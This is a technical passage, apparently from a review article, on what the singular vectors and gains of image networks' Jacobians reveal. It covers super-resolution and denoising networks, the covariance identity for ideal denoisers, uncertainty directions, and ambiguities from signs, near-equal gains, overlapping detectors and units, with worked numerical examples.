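They also computed the leading eigenvectors of the Jacobian of an ordinary diffusion model, an image generator built around a denoiser. The input was a set of separate Gabor patches, some of which lined up to suggest a horizontal and a vertical contour. The eigenvectors joined these patches into continuous contours that extended well beyond any one patch. Yun and colleagues call such analysis "only local and anecdotal", because it describes one image at a time and doesn't explain how the network produces the result.

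### Better models and higher-level objects

The claim that better models capture higher-level objects is based on a photograph of a zebra. EDSR's output patterns showed visible parts of the animal. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues then picked the PixelShuffle network's output pattern for the same area, a back leg, and found no clear local features in it. EDSR's residual was concentrated on the back and neck, while the PixelShuffle network's was spread over the whole image.

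EDSR also produced the better enlargement, but two networks are too few to connect image quality with how the patterns look. The networks differ greatly in size and probably in training, and either difference could affect the patterns. No score measured how closely a pattern matched an object.

Graikos and colleagues have since made a numerical comparison, though of image generators: the small SiT-S, the large SiT-XL, and a version of SiT-XL trained with an additional technique. The leading eigenvalues of the Jacobian were smallest in SiT-S and largest in the last model, and the three models ranked in the same order on a standard image-quality score. Their denoising errors did not clearly separate them.

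This supports a link between the size of the gains and the quality of a generator, but doesn't show that better models have more object-like patterns. Graikos and colleagues write that the better models capture sharper variation, but they too judged this from pictures.

### Why an eye-shaped output is not an eye detector

An eye-shaped output pattern does not by itself show that EDSR has learned what eyes look like, because the photograph that set the network's switches contained that eye. The switch positions determine the matrix, and they already carry information about the eye's outline.

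An untrained network can show the same effect. Suppose it subtracts ½ from every pixel, applies a ReLU and then blurs the row with the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4. Its input is a row of twelve pixels. The pixels have value 1 in a wide object at pixels 3, 4 and 5 and a narrow object at pixel 10, and 0 everywhere else. Only the ReLUs at those four pixels are on, so the columns of F for all other pixels are zero.

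The first input pattern is (0.52, 0.68, 0.52) on pixels 3 to 5 and zero elsewhere, with a gain of 0.87. Its output pattern is a soft hump over the wide object. The second input pattern is a single lit pixel at position 10, with a gain of 0.61, and its output is a smaller hump over the narrow object. Someone who saw only these pictures might conclude that the network has separate detectors for wide and narrow objects. If the objects move without touching each other or the border, the patterns move with them.

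The oscillating input patterns of EDSR can be misread in a related way. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues write that the network reacts to a stimulus like a Gabor wavelet "by triggering image objects", but in their experiment the photograph set the switches and the oscillation passed through the frozen network. If the oscillation were the only input to the unfrozen EDSR, it would set the switches itself, and there would be no reason to expect an eye in the output.

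In the twelve-pixel network, F turns the negative of the first input pattern into a negative hump, but the real network outputs a black row because none of its ReLUs are on.

EDSR's switches depend on many layers of learned filters, and some of what it learned about eyes may well affect its patterns. The pictures cannot separate that influence from the outline already in the photograph, but they do show where the frozen operator has its highest gains.

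Recognisable pictures that come from the input have also been found in research on image classifiers. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet send a class score back through a classifier, and both are known for producing clear images that hardly depend on the chosen class. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) attributes this to partial recovery of the input image, caused by local connections and the way both methods apply a ReLU in the backward pass. This explanation does not carry over directly to EDSR's singular vectors, because multiplying by Fᵀ uses the stored switch positions, as an ordinary gradient does, and the paper's analysis excludes ordinary gradients.

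Navarrete Michelini and colleagues cite research showing that judging such methods by their visual appeal is misleading, and they leave open whether their pictures would help anyone predict when a network will fail.

### Later work on restoration networks

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeated these experiments on a newer super-resolution or other restoration network. The closest studies examined rows or columns, or used a generator.

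*Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* shows two rows of the Jacobian of SwinIR, a transformer-based restoration network. The network had trained only at noise level 25 (on the 0–255 pixel scale), and the test image had a level of 5. The ordinary network's filters, which are these rows, were diffuse, and its output was too smooth. In a second version, a wrapper subtracts the image's mean and divides by its standard deviation before the network runs, then reverses both steps. That version's filters followed the edges, and its output was closer to the clean image. The improvement in the image was measured numerically, but the description of the filters again relies on two examples.

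*DIPA* (2026) examines columns of a learned component in an image reconstruction algorithm by estimating the component's response to single lit pixels. It explicitly presents this analysis as descriptive and does not claim that the component's eigenvalues fully characterise the algorithm.

*Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) does compute singular vectors, for a generator of small photographs, and compares them with random directions, which the 2019 experiments did not do. It adds either leading input singular vectors or random directions to the generator's starting point and runs the real network again. The first three singular vectors produced coherent changes in pose, shape, viewpoint or background, while the random directions left the generated image almost the same.

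Changes were larger along the leading vectors because those vectors have the highest gains by definition. The changed images still looked like plausible photographs, which does not follow from the definition, and we learn more about the generator from this than from a printed vector.

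## Denoisers: singular vectors with a statistical meaning

In Gaussian noise removal, the Jacobian of the best possible denoiser is the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by the noise variance. Its leading singular vectors are the directions in which the clean image remains most uncertain. This gives a standard for judging the singular vectors of a trained denoiser. There is no such standard for a pair of singular vectors published for EDSR, because nobody knows what the matrix of a perfect super-resolution network would look like.

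### The Jacobian of the ideal denoiser

Let the noisy image be y = x + n, where x is the clean image and n adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel. (Papers on denoising write σ for the noise level, but σ already stands for a singular value here.) Many clean images could have produced the same y, some more probably than others. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is their average, weighted by probability:

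f*(y) = E[x | y].

Denoising networks usually learn by minimising the squared error, so f* is the function they approximate.

To find the Jacobian of f*, we need to know how this average moves when y changes. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a candidate image x is proportional to

p(x) exp(−‖y − x‖²/2s²),

where p(x) is the probability of x before we see y. A small step d in y changes the logarithm of this weight by dᵀ(x − y)/s². The weights must still sum to one, so we subtract the average change, and the relative change in the weight of x becomes dᵀ(x − f*(y))/s². Candidates that lie in the direction of the step gain weight, and those on the other side of the average lose it. The average therefore moves by

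E[(x − f*(y))(x − f*(y))ᵀ | y] d/s².

The expectation is the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one, so

J = Cov(x | y)/s².

The noise has to be Gaussian, but the clean images can follow any distribution. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, reach the same result through the score, which is the gradient of log p(y), the log-probability of the noisy image. The ideal denoiser is f*(y) = y + s²∇log p(y), and differentiating once more gives

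J = I + s²∇² log p(y).

This form makes the symmetry obvious, because second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation.

A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so each u with non-zero gain is the same image as its v. The remaining variance along v is s²σ. The leading vector v₁ is the direction in which the plausible clean images differ most.

### A Gaussian example

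In a two-pixel example, the pixel values are Gaussian with mean zero. Their shared brightness, along v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, has variance 4, and their contrast, along v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, has variance 0.25. The noise variance is 1.

For a Gaussian signal with variance λ, the ideal denoiser multiplies the noisy value by λ/(λ + s²), and the remaining variance is λs²/(λ + s²). The gains are 4/5 = 0.8 for brightness and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for contrast. The remaining variances are also 0.8 and 0.2, consistent with the identity when s = 1. The Jacobian has rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5) and maps the noisy image (5, 3) to (3.4, 3.0).

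If the noise variance rises to 4, the gains fall to 0.5 and 0.06, but the remaining variances rise to 2 and 0.24. A smaller gain at a higher noise level therefore doesn't mean less uncertainty. To compare uncertainty across noise levels, we have to multiply each gain by the noise variance s².

Brightness is the most uncertain direction after denoising, even though the measurement was most informative about it. Its variance fell by 80%, from 4 to 0.8, while the variance of the contrast fell by only 20%. For Gaussian signals, the gain always equals the fractional drop in variance.

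That equality fails for other distributions. Suppose a single pixel is either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the noise variance is again 1. The ideal denoiser is f*(y) = 2 tanh(2y), and its gain is 4/cosh²(2y). At y = 0 both values are still equally likely, so the output is 0 and the measurement has removed none of the variance, which remains 4. The gain is also 4. At y = 3 the output is almost exactly 2, and the gain is 0.0001.

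An ideal denoiser can therefore have a gain above 1 at an ambiguous input, but its average gain in any fixed direction is at most 1. The noisy image is itself an estimate with error variance s² in that direction, so the ideal denoiser's average remaining variance there is at most s².

### The signal subspace

Mohan and colleagues measured these quantities in a trained bias-free DnCNN. They computed the full singular value decomposition of its Jacobian for ten natural images of 40 by 40 pixels, with a noise level of 50 on the 0–255 scale. Most of each Jacobian's 1,600 singular values were close to zero, so the network discards most directions of the input. The other three bias-free architectures gave similar results.

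Training on squared error explains why small gains are common. A formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues use for this purpose, gives the mean squared error of any reasonably smooth denoiser as the expected value of

‖y − f(y)‖² + 2s² tr J − s²N,

where N is the number of pixels and tr J is the sum of the eigenvalues of J. Every gain adds to the second term, so it has to earn its place by bringing the output closer to the noisy image. For the brightness in the Gaussian example, a gain g gives an error of 5(1 − g)² + 2g − 1. The minimum is at g = 0.8, where the error is 0.8.

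Mohan and colleagues also compared each output singular vector with its input singular vector, and found that the two were nearly the same image when the gain was non-negligible. This agrees with the identity and rules out large negative eigenvalues among those pairs, which would give the two vectors opposite signs. But it does not show that the gains equal the true remaining variances. The fixed blur (1, 2, 1)/4 on a ring of eight pixels is also symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, though its weights are not learned from images.

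They call the span of the vectors with non-negligible gain the signal subspace, and define its effective dimension as

d = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

If J is a projection, with k gains equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, then d = k. In general, s²d is the expected energy of the noise that passes through J. The evidence for a subspace is that many singular values are near zero. The value of d alone is not enough, because 1,600 gains of 0.25 give the same d as 100 gains of 1.

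The effective dimension d fell roughly as 1/s as the noise level s increased. If J leaves the clean image almost unchanged, the mean squared error comes mainly from the noise that passes through, s²d, and therefore grows roughly in proportion to s. With projection onto a fixed subspace, it would grow as s². Mohan and colleagues measured this slower growth in their networks, even when they trained them only on noise levels up to 10.

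This calculation leaves out the signal that the denoiser removes. In the Gaussian example, s²d is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but the total error is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The missing 0.32 is the error from shrinking the true brightness and contrast. For an ideal denoiser, the exact expected error is s² times the average sum of the gains, not of their squares. The two sums are equal if every gain is 0 or 1, as in a projection, but in general they differ.

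The subspaces at different noise levels were nested. For ten clean images, more than 95% of the axes found at higher noise levels lay within the subspace found at the lowest, s = 10. A random direction has only a fraction d/1,600 of its energy in a given subspace of dimension d. So as the noise increases, the network mostly drops patterns rather than replacing them with new ones.

The evidence that the network adapts to the image is that its singular vectors change with the photograph. In the two examples that Mohan and colleagues print, the vectors with non-negligible gain contain features of the clean image, while those with gains near zero look like noise. The falling dimension and the nesting do not show adaptation, because the linear denoiser in the Gaussian example has both. Its singular vectors are the same at every noise level, and its effective dimension falls from 0.68 to 0.25 when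 the noise variance rises from 1 to 4.

Projecting the clean image onto the signal subspace preserved nearly all of its energy at noise levels from 10 to 100, averaged over 50 images. This largely follows from the network denoising well. A bias-free network's output is exactly Jy, so patterns with gains near zero contribute almost nothing to it. If the output is close to the clean image, most of the clean image must lie in the span of the other patterns.

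The lack of biases also limits how closely the network can match the identity. If only one clean image were possible, its covariance would be zero, and so would the ideal Jacobian. But a bias-free network with J = 0 cannot output that image. A brighter input must give a proportionally brighter output, so the network behaves as though the overall brightness were always uncertain.

### Harmonic patterns on a face

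Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a larger bias-free denoiser, a UNet with 7.6 million parameters, on 100,000 CelebA face photographs reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They decomposed its Jacobian at a noisy test face with s = 0.15, for pixel values from 0 to 1. They assumed the Jacobian was symmetric, citing measurements by Mohan and colleagues, and computed eigenvectors instead of singular vectors.

The patterns oscillate along the contours of the face and within its smooth regions, and the oscillations become finer as the gain falls. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. The clean face had large coefficients on only a few of these patterns, and the coefficients fell quickly along with the gains. The denoiser could therefore suppress most of the patterns, and the noise in them, while losing little of the face.

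EDSR, an upscaler that has to restore fine detail, has its highest gains for fine oscillations, whereas this denoiser has them for coarse ones. The covariance identity offers an explanation for the denoiser, because it ties higher gain to more variance remaining after denoising. Brightness in photographs usually varies much more at coarse scales than at fine ones, so more variance can remain at coarse scales, as with brightness and contrast in the two-pixel example.

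The patterns probably don't come from memorised training photographs. With 100,000 training faces, the denoising error was virtually the same on training and test images. Two networks trained on separate sets of that size also generated nearly identical faces when they started from the same noise. But their agreement doesn't prove that either network is ideal, because they could share an error. It also doesn't show whether the harmonic shapes come from faces or from the architecture. Kadkhodaie and colleagues investigated that question with disks, synthetic contours and shuffled faces.

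### Displaying what remains uncertain

A denoiser normally returns one image, even if the noise has hidden something important. Manor and Michaeli (2023), in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, use the leading vectors to show what else the clean image could have been. Like Graikos and colleagues later, they compute these vectors from forward passes alone, but they use a small finite-difference step. The variance along v is estimated by s² times the length of Jv. Adding positive and negative multiples of v to the denoised image gives a row of alternative restorations.

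For faces under strong noise (s = 122), one direction changed the colour of a moustache, another the thickness of the lips, and another how far the mouth was open. In natural images, some directions changed the cracks in an old vase or the stripes of a tiger. In microscope images, some changed the size of cells or whether a dividing wall was present, which could matter to a biologist. If a user selects a region, the algorithm sets v to zero outside it at every step.

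The variance alone doesn't tell us whether the alternatives form a continuous range or a choice between two. Manor and Michaeli prove that further derivatives of the denoiser contain this information. Along a fixed direction v of length one, let m be the component of the denoised image and let a prime mark the derivative with respect to a step along v. The next three central moments of the clean image along v, which describe its spread, skew and tails, are

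μ₂ = s²m′, μ₃ = s²μ₂′, μ₄ = s²μ₃′ + 3μ₂².

For the pixel that is either 2 or −2, these formulas give μ₂ = 4, μ₃ = 0 and μ₄ = −32 + 48 = 16 at y = 0. A Gaussian with variance 4 would have a fourth moment of 48. The smallest fourth moment possible with this variance is 16, and only a distribution with two equally likely values has it. The denoiser's output of 0 is halfway between the two values and is not a possible clean value.

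Manor and Michaeli found a similar case in a noisy handwritten digit. Along its third leading direction, the estimated distribution had two peaks, one at a 4 and the other at a 9, and the denoised image lay between them. They estimate such distributions by computing derivatives of the denoiser up to third order and choosing the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the resulting moments. Because the derivatives are sensitive to numerical error, they run the networks in double precision.

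Their theory requires white Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation. Real microscope noise is probably neither exactly white nor exactly Gaussian, so for those images they estimated the standard deviation from the difference between the input and the output. They judged the results plausible by eye.

The identity also doesn't help with super-resolution, where the input is missing pixels rather than noisy. *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components* (2023) describes a network that works alongside an image restoration method and learns to output the directions of uncertainty. Each training example provides only one error image, and the leading direction of a single error is the error itself, which can't be predicted at test time. The network therefore has to learn the directions from many examples.

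### Symmetry by construction

An ordinary network has no reason to have an exactly symmetric Jacobian, but a different design can guarantee one. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, trained a network called GradResNet to output a log-probability for the noisy image, and used its gradient as the score in

f(y) = y + s²∇log p(y).

The network computes the denoised image from the gradient of a single function, using one forward pass and one backward pass. The Jacobian contains second derivatives of that function, so it is symmetric whatever weights the network learns. Computing the output from a gradient requires an activation function whose slope changes smoothly, so Thiry and Guth replaced the ReLUs with one.

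The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Thiry and Guth measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. At s = 25, a GradResNet trained only for denoising scored 29.28, compared with 29.07 for DnCNN and 29.20 for DRUNet, a stronger conventional denoiser. Also training the network to classify images reduced its score to 29.00. Its preliminary results as an image generator were worse than those of standard diffusion models.

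For one CIFAR-10 image with s = 50, the three largest eigenvalues were 2.71, 2.16 and 2.03, and the two smallest in magnitude were 0.000028 and −0.000019. An exact covariance matrix can't have a negative eigenvalue. The negative value here is small enough to be a rounding error, but the design doesn't prevent negative eigenvalues of larger magnitude. Symmetry guarantees only that the output is the gradient of some function, which need not be the log-probability of real images.

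A less strict approach is to penalise asymmetry during training. *Conservative Flows* (2026) proposes this for generative models and applies the penalty to the denoiser's Jacobian because that is numerically more stable than applying it to the score's. Either Jacobian would work because, by the formula J = I + s²∇² log p(y), they differ only by rescaling and adding the identity matrix, which cannot create or remove asymmetry.

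### How far trained denoisers depart from the ideal

The training loss compares images, not derivatives, so a network can have a very small error even when its Jacobian is very wrong. Suppose the ideal output for a pixel is 0.8y and the network computes 0.8y + 0.01 sin(100y). The outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but the network's derivative varies between −0.2 and 1.8 instead of staying at 0.8.

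*Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (Hen, Tirer and colleagues, 2025) reports such departures in a widely used denoiser for 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet pictures. In tests on 50 samples at each noise level, the Jacobian's smallest eigenvalue was negative and the Jacobian deviated significantly from symmetry. Hen and colleagues also trained a small denoiser on artificial data for which they could calculate the ideal Jacobian exactly, and found that the trained denoiser's Jacobian differed from it. Some image restoration methods multiply by the denoiser's Jacobian, and they conclude that its errors can harm the restored images.

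This doesn't necessarily contradict the near-symmetry that Mohan and colleagues reported. Their network was smaller, and they compared u with v only for the patterns with non-negligible gain. Imagine a Jacobian for 1,600 pixels in which 100 patterns have gain 1 and u = v, while the other 1,500 have gain 0.2 and each u is unrelated to its v. The leading patterns look perfectly symmetric. A measure of the whole matrix gives a different impression:

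‖J − Jᵀ‖²/‖J‖² = 120/160 = 0.75.

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. The ratio is 0 for a symmetric matrix and about 2 for a random one.

*Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) estimates this ratio for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA without storing the Jacobian. It multiplies random images by the Jacobian and by its transpose, then averages the squared difference between the two results. However, these networks output the score, whose Jacobian is (J − I)/s², where J is the denoiser's Jacobian. In the imaginary example, subtracting the identity leaves the asymmetry at 120 but raises the denominator from 160 to about 1,560, so the ratio falls to 0.08. A low ratio is therefore weaker evidence of symmetry for a score network than for a denoiser.

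The three image generators that Graikos and colleagues compared provide indirect evidence that some models have inaccurate gains. Their denoising errors were similar, but their leading eigenvalues differed. All three worked on the same images in the same representation, so there is only one ideal Jacobian at each noisy input, and at most one model can have the correct gains.

Another departure arises because the networks of Mohan and colleagues and of Kadkhodaie and colleagues receive only the noisy image, not the noise level. If s is uncertain, the derivation above gives the covariance between x and (x − y)/s² instead of Cov(x | y)/s², and that matrix need not be symmetric. The effect is probably small in large images, because thousands of pixels are enough to estimate the noise level quite accurately.

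We can test the gains when clean images are available. Graikos and colleagues use the fact that the ideal denoiser's error, x − f*(y), has the same covariance as the clean image given y. The squared error along v should therefore average s²σ. In the Gaussian example, it should average 0.8 along v₁ and 0.2 along v₂. For a trained network, one could compute v₁ and σ₁ for many noisy images, measure the squared error along each v₁, and compare its average with the average of s²σ₁. If the squared error is much larger on average, the network is overconfident, even if its Jacobian is symmetric.

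### Uncertain directions and detected features

Mohan and colleagues describe their leading vectors as image features that the network preserves, while Manor and Michaeli treat the same kind of vector as a direction of uncertainty. A leading vector shaped like a moustache could therefore mean that the network has detected a moustache, or that the noise makes the moustache's colour uncertain. Both can be true of the same face, but only the uncertainty interpretation follows from the covariance identity.

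The pixel that is either 2 or −2 shows how the two readings differ. The gain is nearly zero at y = 3, where the denoiser can identify the value almost with certainty, and 4 at y = 0, where it cannot identify the value at all. Thiry and Guth describe their leading eigenvectors as large-scale features that the denoiser amplifies. If their network were ideal, the eigenvalue of 2.71 would mean that the variance left along that pattern was 2.71 times the noise variance, a standard deviation of 82 grey levels, so the noisy image would have left that feature largely unresolved.

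In a bias-free ReLU network, we can compute both quantities. The output contains the amount σ(vᵀy) of the pattern u, and s²σ estimates the variance that remains along v. The Gaussian denoiser also has no constant term, so we can use it to show how the two quantities differ. For the noisy image (5, 3), the output contains 4.5 units of the brightness pattern v₁, and the remaining standard deviation along v₁ is 0.9. For (1, −1), the output contains none of v₁, but the remaining standard deviation is still 0.9. A printed picture of v₁ and its gain would be identical for both images.

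## What the decomposition does not determine

A singular vector and its singular value don't measure how much of the pattern a photograph contains. Once we have chosen units for the pixels, a matrix determines its singular values completely, but the signs of the singular vectors are arbitrary, and vectors with equal singular values are determined only up to a rotation.

### Signs

If u and v form a pair, so do −u and −v, because F(−v) = −Fv = σ(−u). Both must change sign together, since reversing only one would require a negative gain. A bright spot on a dark background could therefore just as well be printed as a dark spot on a bright background, and we cannot tell from the print whether the network brightens or darkens that spot in the photograph.

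Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, show this ambiguity in eigenfaces. They repeatedly computed the leading eigenfaces of 200 photographs chosen at random from a set of 265, which showed ten people. From one run to another, the second eigenface and occasionally the third turned into its photographic negative. Two standard MATLAB routines also returned opposite signs for three pairs of singular vectors of the same small matrix.

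They choose the sign that agrees with most of the data. For an output pattern u, they take its dot product with each column of the matrix, square each result while keeping its sign, and add them up. If the sum is negative, u has the wrong sign. They do the same for v with the rows, and if the two sums disagree in sign, they follow the one with the larger magnitude.

For the two-pixel upscaler, whose rows are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), this rule makes the first pair positive. It cannot determine the sign of the second pair, because the products of (1, −1) with the three rows are 1, 0 and −1, which cancel. A simpler rule for networks is to choose the sign that makes vᵀx₀ positive, where x₀ is the photograph that set the switches. The printed u then has the same sign as its contribution to the network's output for that photograph. With x₀ = (5, 3), the rule selects (1, −1) rather than (−1, 1).

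### Equal and nearly equal gains

The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) doubles both pixels. Its input patterns could be the two single pixels, or (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, or any other two perpendicular directions. In general, if two singular vector pairs have the same gain, we can rotate v₁ and v₂ by any angle within their plane, as long as we rotate u₁ and u₂ by the same angle. For example, a convolutional layer's sine and cosine waves of the same frequency have the same gain, so we can rotate them this way.

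Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network with ReLUs, but near ties cause almost the same trouble. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives an example that it credits to Hsu. With ε = 0.01, it compares these two matrices:

A has the rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99).

B has the rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1).

Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and let B have ones on the diagonal and ε elsewhere. With ε = 0.01, no entry of A differs from the matching entry of B by more than 0.01, and both matrices have gains 1.01 and 0.99. But the leading pattern of A is a single lit pixel, and the leading pattern of B is (1, 1)/√2, 45 degrees away. As ε shrinks toward zero, the matrices get closer together but the angle stays at 45 degrees. Someone comparing the two patterns might conclude that one operator picks out a pixel and the other averages two, although the operators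 are nearly identical.

A small difference of this kind could come from a slightly different input image, another training run or a finite-difference error. It would barely change the gains, because by Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix E to F changes each singular value by at most ‖E‖, the largest gain of E. Two runs with the same gains may still have different patterns.

### Bounds on the rotation

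How far the patterns can turn depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between gains. For symmetric matrices, the classical result comes from Davis and Kahan (1969), in *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces*, and a further paper of theirs from 1970. Suppose A changes to A + E. Take one eigenvalue of A, and let δ be its distance from the nearest eigenvalue of A + E, leaving out the one that corresponds to it. The angle θ between the old and new eigenvectors then satisfies

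sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ.

In the 45-degree example, ‖E‖ is 0.0141 and δ is 1.01 − 0.99 = 0.02. The bound is 0.707, the sine of 45 degrees, so the angle in this example is the largest the theorem allows.

Wedin (1972), in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*, extended the result to matrices that are not symmetric or not square. His theorem covers the whole space spanned by the first k patterns. Let δ be the kth gain of one matrix minus the (k + 1)th gain of the other. If δ is positive, then

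sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ

for the largest angle between the two input spaces, and also for the largest angle between the two output spaces.

Wedin's theorem also has a version for checking a computed pair of singular vectors u and v, which replaces E with the two errors Fv − σu and Fᵀu − σv. The sine of the angle between v and the true v₁ is at most the length of the longer error divided by σ − σ₂. When the upscaler's power iteration is stopped at (5, 4), the longer error has length 0.127 and σ is 1.725. Since σ₂ is 1, the bound is 0.127/0.725 = 0.176, or 10.1 degrees, and the actual angle is 6.3 degrees. If σ₂ were 1.7, the same errors would give a bound of about 5, which doesn't limit the angle because a sine is never greater than 1.

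For a pattern further down the list, such as the sixth, the gaps on both sides matter. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a bound that needs only the gains of the original matrix:

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / min(σⱼ₋₁² − σⱼ², σⱼ² − σⱼ₊₁²).

Suppose the largest gain is 3 and the fifth, sixth and seventh are 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99. This bound then allows a change with ‖E‖ = 0.001 to rotate the sixth pattern by up to 37 degrees. The actual rotation may be much smaller, but the bound gives little support for interpreting that pattern in detail.

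Input and output patterns need not be equally stable. If a change to the network shifts every output image one pixel to the right, wrapping around at the edge, the output patterns shift too, but the input patterns and gains stay the same. Wedin's theorem uses one bound for both sets of patterns, whereas *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) derives separate bounds for each.

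### Comparing spaces instead of patterns

When gains are close, we can compare the spaces that the patterns span. If the columns of V are the first k input patterns from one run and the columns of V′ are those from another, then the singular values of the k × k matrix VᵀV′ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. If all the angles are zero, the spaces are identical, even if no pattern in one run looks like any pattern in the other.

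If we add a third pixel with gain 0.5 to both A and B, their leading patterns are still 45 degrees apart, but the first two patterns of each matrix span the same plane, so both principal angles are zero. Wedin's bound also becomes useful for k = 2, because δ is now 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. Any change with ‖E‖ = 0.0141 that leaves the third gain at 0.5 or less tilts this plane by at most 1.7 degrees.

The space can also be displayed as a map whose value at each pixel is the sum of the squared values of the first k patterns. The map doesn't depend on the patterns' signs or on how the algorithm has rotated them within the space. For both A and B with the extra pixel, the map for k = 2 is (1, 1, 0). The map shows where the space is concentrated, but it loses the stripes and other shapes that make individual patterns interesting.

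The value of k should come just before a large drop in the gains. A published figure should therefore list the gains, including that of the first pattern not shown. Without that gain, the reader can't tell whether the last pattern shown is stable or an arbitrary mixture with the next one.

### Orthogonal patterns from detectors that overlap

A singular vector need not be part of the network's mechanism, even when the gains are well separated. For example, an operator might contain two detectors, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. Each takes the dot product of the input with its own pattern and writes the result to its own output pixel, so the rows of the matrix F are d₁ and d₂.

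The singular vectors must be perpendicular, so they cannot be d₁ and d₂. Instead, they point at 30 and 120 degrees:

v₁ = (0.866, 0.5) with gain 1.22, and v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) with gain 0.71.

The first pattern lies halfway between the two detectors and excites both equally. The second excites them by equal amounts with opposite signs. Neither pattern is a detector, even though the decomposition describes F exactly.

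If one detector is much stronger, the decomposition nearly recovers it. Tripling the response of d₂ moves v₁ to 57 degrees, only 3 degrees from d₂. But v₂ must be perpendicular to v₁, which puts it 33 degrees from d₁. So a leading pattern with a much larger gain than the rest is more likely to be a detector than the patterns after it.

In this example we could find the detectors by looking at the rows of F, the receptive filters, but only because each detector has its own output pixel. If d₁ instead writes the pattern (1, 1)/√2 and d₂ writes (1, −1)/√2, the rows become (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2. These point along 30 and 120 degrees, as the singular vectors do, so neither the rows nor the singular vectors show the detectors.

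The matrix alone doesn't contain enough information to settle the matter. If F = AB, then F is also (AM)(M⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix M, and each choice of M suggests a different set of detectors. The singular value decomposition picks one set by requiring orthogonality on both sides. Other methods rely on assumptions about data:

- A sparse dictionary assumes that each image is a sum of a few elements from a larger collection. The elements can be at any angle to one another, and there can be more of them than pixels. Olshausen and Field's 1996 code is of this kind.
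- Independent component analysis assumes that each image mixes several patterns in statistically independent amounts. At most one of these amounts can have a Gaussian distribution, because independent Gaussian amounts of equal variance remain independent under any rotation.

Suppose each image in a collection contains either p₁ = (1, 0) or p₂ = (0.5, 0.866), multiplied by a random positive or negative amount. The images then lie on two lines, at 0 and 60 degrees. A dictionary restricted to one element per image recovers these two directions. If both patterns are equally common and equally strong, principal component analysis again returns directions at 30 and 120 degrees.

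The filters that detect the patterns in the images can differ from the patterns themselves. A filter that measures the amount of p₁ and ignores p₂ must be perpendicular to p₂, which makes it (1, −0.577). The corresponding filter for p₂ is (0, 1.155). A successful analysis of the images therefore gives a set of patterns and a different set of filters, and the network may use neither. To claim that a network contains a particular detector, we need evidence from its internal units or its behaviour as well as from a factorisation of F.

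### Units

The sharpening kernel (−1, 6, −1)/4 multiplies uniform brightness by 1 and a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels by 2. If we describe an image only by its amounts of these two patterns, the operator is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 2). The singular value decomposition lists the alternating pattern first because its singular value is larger.

Now suppose we measure uniform brightness in units ten times as large. An amount that used to be 10 is now 1 and must still produce the same output, so the matrix changes from diag(1, 2) to diag(10, 2). This reverses the order of the singular vectors, although the operator does the same thing to every image.

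The directions can change as well as the order. In the example with two detectors, the leading pattern was at 30 degrees. If the first pixel uses a unit ten times as large, the leading pattern is at 0.2 degrees when converted back to the old units. This happens because the leading pattern is defined as the input of length one that gives the longest output, and changing one unit changes which inputs have length one.

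Using the scale 0–255 instead of 0–1 for every pixel does not change the patterns. It multiplies all the gains by the same factor if only the input or only the output is rescaled, and leaves them unchanged if both are. Scaling the colour channels by different factors does change the patterns, and preprocessing software often does this by dividing each channel by its own standard deviation. Converting red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels also changes the patterns, unless the conversion is a rotation, with or without scaling all channels by the same factor. A statement about the colour of a leading pattern should therefore specify the colour space and the preprocessing.

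Graikos and colleagues work in a latent space, an autoencoder's compressed representation of images. Steps of equal length in this space may change the picture by very different amounts, depending on their direction, so the direction with the highest latent gain need not change the pixels most. They found displaying the vectors themselves uninformative, so they move the noisy input along each vector and show the new denoised image.

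Their scaling of the input also affects the gains. The noisy input is

x_t = t x₀ + (1 − t)ε,

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is noise with standard deviation 1, and t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. For this input, the ideal Jacobian is

J = t Cov(x₀ | x_t)/(1 − t)².

Dividing the input by t first, so that the clean image had its full strength, would multiply every gain by t. At t = 0.05, the gains are therefore 20 times as large as they would be with that scaling. The choice of scale doesn't affect the comparison of the three models, which all use the same scale at each t, but it does affect how the gains change from one noise level to another.

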